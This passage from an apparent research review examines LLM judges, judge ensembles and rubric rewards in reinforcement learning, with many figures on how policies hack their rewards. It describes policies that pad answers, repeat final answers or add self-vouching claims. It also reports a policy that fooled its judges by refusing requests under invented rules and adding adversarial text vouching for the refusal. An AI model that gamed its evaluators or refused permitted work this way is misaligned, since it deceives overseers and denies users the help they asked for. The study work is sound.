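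More accurate judges may share even more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three amounted to 1.41 effective votes. Adding three Gemini models and five weaker open-weight models raised this to 3.83, but lowered the majority verdict's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5% because the weaker judges made more mistakes. On a second dataset, about safety, the larger panel was more accurate. Because effective votes measure only how much the judges' errors overlap, a developer still has to check accuracy separately.

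The formula also says nothing directly about how often every judge accepts the same wrong answer. That depends on how the errors overlap. In one simple model, the judges all return the same verdict with probability ρ and decide independently otherwise. If each accepts 20% of wrong answers, then

unanimous FPR = 0.2ρ + (1 − ρ) × 0.2ⁿ

With ρ at 0.44, three judges unanimously accept 9.2% of wrong answers, not 0.8%. Nine judges still accept 8.8%.

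### Why training is harder on an ensemble than a fixed test

All of these measurements come from answers that had not been optimised to score well with the judges. A mistake that all the judges share and that is rare in such answers can become common during training.

Suppose the three judges in the discount task have independent errors, except that they all accept any paragraph claiming that the result "holds under alternative specifications". At the start, 1% of unsound paragraphs make this claim, and each judge accepts 20% of the others. The judges unanimously accept 1.8% of unsound paragraphs. Their errors on unsound paragraphs have a correlation of 0.04, so the ensemble is equivalent to 2.8 independent votes. By the time 90% of unsound paragraphs make the claim, the judges unanimously accept 90% of unsound paragraphs. The correlation has risen to 0.78, and the ensemble is equivalent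 to 1.2 independent votes.

Requiring judges to agree unanimously can strengthen the incentive to exploit a flaw they share. If three judges each accept 90% of sound paragraphs independently, a unanimity rule rewards only 73% of those paragraphs, but it still rewards every paragraph that exploits the flaw. A single judge would reward 90% of sound paragraphs, so the exploit would have a smaller advantage over honest work.

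Ensembles can still delay the exploitation of flaws that the judges do not share. In the earlier exposure example, the policy was expected to exploit pattern A at about step 88. If three judges had to agree, and each independently accepted the pattern 60% of the time, they would accept 22% of these answers. Exposure would fall from 3.1 to 1.1 wrongly rewarded answers per step, and the fitted relation would put the takeover near step 250. This is only a rough estimate, because Lyu and colleagues fitted the relation to single judges. The ensemble would not delay the exploitation of a pattern that all three judges always accept.

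Choosing an extra judge to cover the first one's worst flaw may not help either. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, the policy still started by exploiting a different pattern, as it had before, because that one had the highest exposure.

### Four judges and the same late collapse

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested an ensemble in a run long enough for reward hacking to develop. Its method, RLME, asks a judge a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" and uses the logarithm of the probability that the judge replies "Yes" as the reward. The judge sees the problem, the whole solution and the final answer extracted from it, but not the correct answer.

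The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote six answers to each GSM8K problem. It was trained with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. In the first experiment, the policy's current weights also served as the judge. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, closely matching that of a policy trained on the correct answers.

Wang's policies gained almost nothing from reference-free judges on the same kind of problem. The starting models may explain the difference. Wang's policies had been fine-tuned on worked solutions, but Qwen3-4B-Base had not, and its initial performance may have been further below what it was already capable of.

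Rentschler and Roberts then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others contained the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

To see whether more judges would prevent this, they used four: the policy itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo-Base. The reward was the average of the four log-probabilities. It rose more smoothly than the single judge's reward, but accuracy again improved at first, then declined while the reward kept climbing. The policy had returned to formulaic solutions, and most of the judges scored them highly.

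The averaging rule makes this result more informative, because a single firm rejection sharply lowers a mean of logarithms. Suppose three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01. The mean probability is 0.68, but the mean logarithm is −1.23, the same as if all four judges had given it 0.29. A policy could not easily earn a high reward by raising the "Yes" probability from three judges while the fourth's stayed near zero.

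The ensemble was weak in other ways. One member was the policy, so a quarter of the reward came from a model that changed with every update. SmolLM3 had already failed as a single frozen judge in an earlier experiment, with accuracy peaking and then declining. All four judges were small by current standards and judged without reasoning first. Rentschler and Roberts tested one such ensemble and present the result as a graph, without figures for when accuracy fell or by how much. The experiment therefore shows that four judges did not prevent hacking, but not how much they delayed it. A smoother reward curve could also give developers false confidence in the reward.

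Showing the judge a few correct answers helped more than adding three judges. Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single judge and gave it the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, and accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. They suggest that these problems anchor the judge's standard of correctness, but they did not test this explanation. The result needs repeating on other tasks, because it is unclear why an exploit that still earned reward on 99% of problems would not spread.

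### Reward models with different pretraining

Two studies from 2023 examined whether more varied reward models stay reliable for longer, and reached different conclusions. Coste, Anwar and colleagues argued in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles are an effective defence against reward hacking. They compared using the mean of the models' scores with two more cautious rules, which were taking the minimum score and subtracting a penalty for variance from the mean. Their preference labels were synthetic, and their reward models differed in fine-tuning but not in pretraining.

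Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences and varied both pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about answers that were selected to score well with one of them or came from a model trained to do so.

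Reward models with the same pretraining disagreed less and tended to overrate the same answers. Fine-tuning on a limited set of comparisons does not determine how a reward model should score unfamiliar answers, so the model relies on associations from pretraining. Models with the same pretraining start with the same associations, and changing the fine-tuning seed does little to alter those associations.

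The difference also appeared in the final answers. In one test, the largest reward models selected the best of several summaries, and a separate, larger reward model compared that summary with one from the original policy. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed only in fine-tuning and 90% with five that differed in pretraining. How the scores were combined mattered less. The mean was usually among the best methods, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

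During reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models, often with ensembles whose members differed in fine-tuning, and least with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. PaLM 2, a language model that had not learned from the same preferences, detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did, so the favourable results may be somewhat too optimistic.

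Several hacks survived even in the ensembles with different pretraining:

- When the reward favoured helpfulness, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the training data.
- When it favoured good summaries, the summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original.
- When it favoured factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

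Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles capture uncertainty well in borderline cases but underestimate it for answers far from their training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. A penalty for disagreement is then close to zero where it is most needed.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, compared Coste and colleagues' three rules in runs of 3,000 steps. Each ensemble had four reward models with 1.1 billion parameters each and different random seeds. A single reward model, made by averaging the weights of several specialised parts, generally earned higher gold scores than any of the ensembles, and scoring each answer took one model instead of four. Its gold scores still declined after their peak. The gold model had also learned from the same preferences as the models it was used to test, so it may have missed flaws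 that they all shared.

### Correct answers that every judge rejects

Judges can also wrongly reject the same answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" half a point. The judges' strict thresholds let through only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

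The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the policy answered correctly. A majority vote of five judges from different developers rejected ten or eleven of these answers. After 120 training steps, the two policies trained with this vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known, on questions outside the training set. With one of the judges alone, the figures were 82% and 98%. Strictness explains part of the loss, but random rejections that led to as many refusals overall caused fewer refusals on these capitals. A majority vote can remove a mistake that only one judge makes, but these judges all had similar doubts.

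### Ignoring answers on which the judges disagree

A second judge may be useful partly because it helps identify when to ignore both judges. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions with two judges that scored answers against a rubric. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a policy trained on the mean of the scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.307. Policies trained with only one of the judges scored 0.296 and 0.338, so averaging did worse than using the better judge alone.

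They then replaced the reward with the group mean whenever the judges' scores differed by more than 30% of the scale. This gave about 5% of answers an advantage of zero and raised the score to 0.347. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, and more weight on the more confident judge, the score reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. GPT-4o-mini also graded the benchmark, but a model from another company also ranked the method first.

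The gain is less certain than it appears from these figures. On a smaller set of prompts, the policy scored 0.314 with no answers dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped and 0.330 with 5% dropped. There is no obvious reason for dropping 2% to be so harmful, and chance differences between training runs could be as large as the gain. On science questions, the improvement over the best single judge was within the noise.

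The filter should help against an exploit that fools only one judge, because the exploit no longer earns a positive advantage when the other judge gives it a very low score. But the filter also removes that low score, so training does not push the policy away from the exploit. Answers that fool both judges still pass the filter.

### What an extra judge buys

Each extra judge has to read every answer, but the benefit of adding another shrinks quickly. At Kohli's correlation of 0.391, a second judge raises the effective votes from 1 to 1.44, a third raises them to 1.68, and the next six add 0.5 in total. In Huang and colleagues' runs, one small judge added about a quarter to training time, so four running one after another would have roughly doubled it.

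Better ways of combining the votes recover little of the accuracy lost to correlation between judges. Kohli tried methods that weight judges by their estimated reliability, including one with access to the correct labels. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Gupta and Joshi cite another method, which models the causes of the correlation, that beat majority voting on most benchmarks. However, they note that neither approach has been tested as a reward in reinforcement learning.

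The best single judge often did as well as the panel or better. On RewardBench, it was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the majority vote of Kohli's nine judges. Developers need gold labels both to identify that judge and to find out whether a policy has begun to exploit it. A developer who can afford four judges may therefore do better with two that make different mistakes, and paying a statistician to label some of the policy's current answers. None of these experiments compares the two options at equal cost, but in RLME, having correct answers for 1% of the problems protected accuracy better than adding three judges.

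## Weak and strong judges in medicine and science training

Instead of adding judges, a developer can use a better one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by training the same policy on medicine and science questions against a weak judge and a strong one. These questions resemble the interpretation in the discount task more than school mathematics does, because a good answer must make several separate points that no program can check.

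### The rubric reward and the two judges

Each question has its own rubric. The judge marks every criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

All the criteria in the training data had positive weights, so in practice the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met.

The team used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters and public weights. The training settings were otherwise identical.

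A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) supplied the gold labels. The panel applied the same rubrics as the judge, but its verdicts did not affect the reward. The table compares each judge with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained policy.

| Judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
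| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Each row sums to about 100%, so the last two columns are shares of all criteria and understate the error rates as defined earlier. The panel credited the untrained policy with about 25% of the rubric weight in medicine and 30% in science, so the weak judge's false-positive rate was roughly 14% in medicine and 28% in science. J was about 0.6 for the weak judge and 0.8 for the strong one. If their errors had been random, the policy should have learned about three quarters as fast from the weak judge as from the strong one and reached a similar final level.

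The panel members are themselves judges, so the team compared them with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 criterion labels in each subject. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1. The strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its apparent errors may be the panel's. The experts labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison does not show how well the panel judges answers from a policy trained to score highly.

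### The exploitation rate

To separate real improvement from reward hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They define

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the interpretation in the discount task has a rubric with four criteria, and the judge grades the policy's answers at steps 100 and 125.

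| Criterion | Weight | Judge, step 100 | Judge, step 125 | Panel members who accept, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the effect and its uncertainty | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Compares earlier growth in both groups of shops | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Justifies the recommendation | 3 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
| Names a limitation of the data | 2 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 12. Only the second, with a weight of 4, is rejected by all three panel members, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. The third criterion does not count because one panel member accepts it, and the fourth criterion does not count because the judge already credited it at step 100. The definition is conservative, since requiring a majority instead of unanimity would raise the rate to 7/12, or 58%.

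The team calculated the rate on 300 test questions in each subject. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The rate can rise even when the policy is gaining no more undeserved credit than before. Suppose the policy newly earns 60 points of deserved credit and 40 points of undeserved credit between two checkpoints, and later earns 20 and 40. The rate rises from 40% to 67% only because the policy is improving more slowly. Telling whether quality has suffered requires looking at the rewards themselves.

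In medicine, the panel's reward for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. The weak judge's reward, however, kept rising almost to the end. Most of the later training was therefore wasted, but it did not cause a collapse like the one Huang and colleagues saw when their judge began accepting single symbols.

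Results were similar on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports this loss as 25% of the earlier gain, but its scores imply about 20%. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The weak judge's best gain was about three quarters of the strong judge's, so a developer who could afford only the weak judge would have benefited a great deal from stopping at step 200.

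The team repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These policies gave better answers, earning more reward from the panel, but their exploitation rates (the share of new credit that was undeserved) also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each combination of policy and judge was trained only once, but the rate rose in all four runs with the weak judge.

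### What the judges wrongly credited

To find out how the judges went wrong, the team had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 undeserved credits, leaving out the subject matter. They sorted the descriptions into three groups, which the discount task can illustrate:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The rubric asks for the effect and its uncertainty, and the judge credits a paragraph that gives only the effect.
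- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The rubric asks for a warning that the discounted shops may have been growing faster already. The paragraph says only that the shops differed, and the judge infers the rest.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The rubric asks for a comparison of growth before the discount, and the judge credits a general remark about growth.

The most common specific mistake, at 32.9% of all cases, was to mark a criterion as met when only one of its two required parts was met. The judges did this even though their instructions said that every part must be met. Splitting such criteria into separate items might work better than repeating the instruction, but the team did not test this.

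The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy apparently earned more credit through mistakes the judge already made, much as Wang's policies did with ordinary arithmetic errors, rather than by discovering a new trick. Judges that make the same kinds of mistake may add little to one another in an ensemble, although sorting mistakes into three broad groups could hide differences in which answers fooled each judge.

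### The self-internalization gap

Calculating the exploitation rate is expensive because three frontier models must assess the policy's answers at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes with and without access to the rubric.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how likely the same policy was to write each answer with the rubric and without it:

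gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative, because these answers are more likely when the policy can see the rubric. If the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3, and hiding the rubric makes a typical token about 26% less likely. If training then raises the log-probability without the rubric to −0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.1 and the reduction to about 10%, because the policy has learned to write more as if it could see the rubric.

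This is a useful target because the policy already followed a rubric well when it could see one. Before training, the panel scored the answers it wrote with the rubric visible at 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. The medicine score was about twice the best that training achieved with the rubric hidden. The scores with the rubric visible stayed high throughout training with the weak judge, so the gap did not shrink merely because the answers written with the rubric got worse.

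The gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the four main runs. The gap stopped closing partway through training with the weak judge but kept closing until the end with the strong judge. In every run, it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward.

The gap was also useful for larger policies. In the medical runs with the weak judge, selecting by the gap gave the panel's best checkpoint for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, at steps 250 and 200. For the policy with 32 billion parameters, it gave step 325, while the panel's reward peaked at step 400. Compared with the panel's best checkpoint, selecting by the gap lowered panel reward by at most 0.13%, while selecting by the judge's reward lowered it by 0.45% to 1.81%. The weak judge's reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint, so it gave no useful signal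 to stop.

These results are promising, but the correlations are high partly because both measures improve early in training. A developer also has to train past the peak to recognise it, then return to an earlier checkpoint. The more serious limitation is that relying on the gap means treating the rubric as the goal. If the rubric leaves out something important, the gap can keep improving while the answers get worse.

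### Judge error and rubric error

This happened with the strong judge in medicine. When the same three panel models used the rubric to compare answers from the trained and untrained policies, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%.

Two separate errors can therefore make the judge's reward a poor guide to quality:

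judge's reward − quality = (judge's reward − panel's reward) + (panel's reward − quality)

The first difference is judge error, which occurs when the judge misapplies the rubric. The second is rubric error, which remains even when the panel applies the rubric correctly. A stronger judge can reduce only judge error. In the discount task, a paragraph might meet all four criteria but contain an invented claim about customer loyalty. A perfect judge would still give it full marks, because the rubric has no criterion against invented claims.

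Without the rubric, the panel scored several aspects of each answer from 1 to 7. The table gives the scores for the medical policy trained with the strong judge, and the changes when the team repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Aspect | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
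| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90.2% of their weight was on criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 8.6% was on criteria that rewarded the absence of something undesirable, such as a false statement. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. On a 100-point reward scale, the first change added about 13.4 points (0.902 × 14.9) and the second subtracted less than 0.2 (0.086 × 2.0).

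Giving the existing absence criteria more weight would probably not be enough. If the policy's behaviour changed by the same amounts, these criteria would need about 88% of the weight for the loss to cancel the gain. They barely captured the decline in quality, so the rubrics also need criteria for problems they currently miss, such as padding and irrelevant material. The team did not train a policy with such a rubric, though rewriting the reward system during training helped in EvoRS.

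The panel's preference for the untrained policy may overstate the damage. The instructions for the comparison without a rubric told the panel's models to count false claims, to consider conciseness among other aspects, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions put the trained policy at a disadvantage because its answers were nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters compared with 2,086.

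Longer answers have more chances to include errors, so part of the fall in factual correctness may reflect length rather than less reliable knowledge. As the policy met more presence criteria on a question, it tended to make more incorrect claims, but the proportion of its claims that were incorrect barely changed. People did not compare the two sets of answers, so it is unclear how many patients or doctors would share the panel's preference.

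Among HealthBench questions where both methods produced a clear winner, the panel without a rubric preferred the untrained policy only 57% of the time. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to absence criteria, but the policy had not trained on those rubrics, so this result does not show that a more balanced rubric would solve the problem.

A stronger judge still reduced the overall harm. In medicine, the overall quality score fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons when the judges did not see a rubric.

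Better rubrics can help even when the form of the reward stays the same. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writers had reference answers, and 32.0 when they did not.

### Where the 81% and 92% figures come from

The strong judge's success suggests that developers might choose a judge by its accuracy. The figures of 81% and 92% cited earlier come from only a few judges, so they are weak evidence for an accuracy threshold. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a test of 2,000 answers, half of them correct, in which the judge also sees the correct answer. They then used five of the tested systems as rewards for a 3-billion-parameter policy trained on mathematics problems.

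| Reward | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 60.95% |
| math-verify, a rule-based checker | 66.95% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 81.10% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 92.00% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.80% |

The last two produced significant gains, and Yan and colleagues warn that weaker judges may reduce a policy's ability. They tested no judges with accuracy between 81.10% and 92.00%, so their results don't show whether there is a threshold in that range or where it would be. Because half the answers in the test were right, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, or 0.62 for the judge at 81.10%. The policy should still have been able to learn if errors at that level were random, so the kind of errors the judge made probably mattered as well as how many it made.

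The judges' accuracy also depends on having the correct answers. Without them, it fell from 81.10% to 62.10% for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 92.00% to 74.40% for the larger one. A developer who needs a judge that works without reference answers could easily overestimate its accuracy by looking only at the higher figures.

VerifyBench results do not transfer reliably to rubrics either. GPT-4o-mini scored 92.85%, above the supposed safe level, yet it was the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 94.00% on VerifyBench but agreed with the medical panel on only 61.9% of criteria. A judge below 81% also does not always leave the policy worse than it began. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the science panel only 75.8% of the time, but the panel's reward still ended training higher than it started.

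### A 4-billion-parameter judge and a 30-billion-parameter one

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared two judges on short Python problems. The judges read the code and predicted whether it would pass each unit test. The team could also run the tests, which gave them reliable gold labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy once with each judge.

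| Reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 judge, 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3 judge, 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Running the unit tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

The scores are average rewards from running the tests on 90 validation problems. The untrained policy scored 0.487. The policy trained with the smaller judge peaked at step 39, then declined while the judge's reward kept rising, but it still finished well above its starting score. The policy trained with the larger judge came close to the one trained on the tests.

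Random errors were much less harmful. When Plesner and colleagues reversed every test result for a randomly chosen 30% of groups, the policy's average score late in training fell by about 2 points out of 100. The policy trained with the smaller judge had a final score 23 points below that of the policy trained with real tests. This suggests that the judge's errors were systematic, although the team did not match the two error rates.

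Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct answers, but a smaller share of the answers the smaller judge accepted were correct. That share also depends on how often the policy goes wrong, as with the self-critic in Li and Shi's experiment. A fair comparison would therefore require giving both judges the same answers, which the team did not do.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of size, because each judge had only one run and the two models differed in more than parameter count. The larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it may not need more computation per token than the smaller one.

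### When a larger judge helps

Wang found that policies tended to fool more accurate judges to a lesser extent, but comparisons using rubrics show that whether a judge writes its critique before or after its verdict can matter as much as its size. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with judges of 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. When each judge wrote a critique and then marked a criterion as true or false, the larger judge produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, by at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the verdict came first, the larger judge did better in only three of eight.

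Zhang and colleagues suggest that a mistaken critique can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. Huang and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their policy fooled a generative judge. Many of the differences in Zhang and colleagues' results were small compared with the variation between runs, so the results do not establish that a small judge is as good as a large one. They do suggest that changing the order of the output is worth trying before switching to a larger judge.

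A small judge can also do better without writing a verdict. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) froze a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations to predict whether GPT-4o would mark a criterion as met. On science questions, the classifier scored a macro-F1 of 0.835 out of 1, compared with 0.443 when the same model wrote its verdicts and 0.609 when a model with 8 billion parameters did so.

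As a reward, the small judge raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. The larger judge raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to score the answers. Xie and colleagues had trained the small judge's classifier on labels for similar questions, an advantage the larger judge lacked. The small judge also gave continuous scores, which may have produced fewer ties under GRPO. With the same kind of classifier, the larger model was slightly more accurate, at 0.864, so size still helped.

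Among larger models, the benefit of using a bigger judge may be smaller still. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge was competitive with a 235-billion-parameter one and with Claude Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The 235-billion-parameter judge was slightly better at distinguishing between answers in the same group. Claude Sonnet gave more reward to long answers, and the policy trained with it reached the length limit more often.

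## Reasoning judges and the policy that fooled stronger models

Developers can strengthen a judge without enlarging it by having it reason at length before it scores an answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in runs of up to 1,200 steps. By reading the answers, they found that a policy had learned to deceive its judge, the larger model that supplied the gold labels, and a third model that had no part in the training. The scores alone had suggested that reasoning judges prevented reward hacking.

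### The experiment

Like Gao and colleagues, the team used a large model as the gold judge. They chose GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, and set it to its highest reasoning effort. It scored about 164,000 answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores.

Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score directly. Reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, a process called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

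reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

A judge that gave 6 to an answer with a gold score of 8 received a reward of 0.95, and one that was off by 9 points, the maximum, received 0. This second stage mainly fixed formatting. Before it, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because the text never stopped.

Each judge then provided the only reward for training policies with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO. The reward was the judge's expected score, so a judge that put 60% of its probability on 8 and 40% on 7 returned 7.6. The team prompted each judge to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor, because such answers had appeared in preliminary runs. The team tracked true quality by having GPT-OSS-120B score the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out instructions.

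### Similar test scores, opposite results

Before training the policies, the team measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The table compares this agreement with how the policies' gold scores later changed.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores in training |
|---|---|---|
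| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Fell after a peak |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Fell after a peak |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort |
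| 4B, distilled reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | Kept rising |

How closely a judge agreed with the gold judge did not predict how well the policies trained with it would perform. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter judge with distilled reasoning did, but its policies ended up performing badly, while the smaller judge's policies appeared to perform well.

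With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 while their gold scores fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it. The team also tried a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, at four strengths with the largest judge, but this didn't prevent the fall either.

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also earned almost the maximum reward, but their gold scores rose too, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold scores instead peaked and then fell, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

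Liu and colleagues suggest that the policies had by then explored enough to discover an effective strategy. Steady reinforcement of a rare strategy would produce the same shape. If one answer in 10,000 uses the strategy at the start and each step raises its odds by 1%, it appears in 1.4% of answers at step 500, 10% at step 700, 68% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 1,200. The growth rate is invented, but the example shows why a test of 300 to 500 steps, the usual length in the experiments described so far, could end before such a strategy became common.

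### What the policy had learned

The policy typically refused the user's request by citing a rule it had invented, then added text vouching for the refusal. The team inspected more than 100 answers from the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and found this strategy throughout.

GPT-OSS-120B gave these answers high marks. In one judgement that the paper reproduces, it accepted the invented rule as genuine, noted no adversarial content and gave a score of 9. The team rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

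The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, compares each answer with a baseline model's. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software engineering and mathematics problems, it scored only 39.1%.

A second Llama policy did better on both creative writing (90.8%) and hard prompts (86.2%). Its judge, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. This policy also relied on adversarial text. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so long training against a reasoning judge does not always produce such effective deception.

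### Why the distilled judges looked better

The three ablations in the table suggest what a judge needs to train a policy with a high gold score. The first removed distillation, so the judge learned to reason only from rewards for correct scores. At 4 billion parameters, this lowered agreement by less than a point, but the policies' gold scores then fell as they had with non-reasoning judges. The second gave the non-reasoning judge a rubric that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each instruction. Agreement rose to the highest level in the table, but the reward hacking continued.

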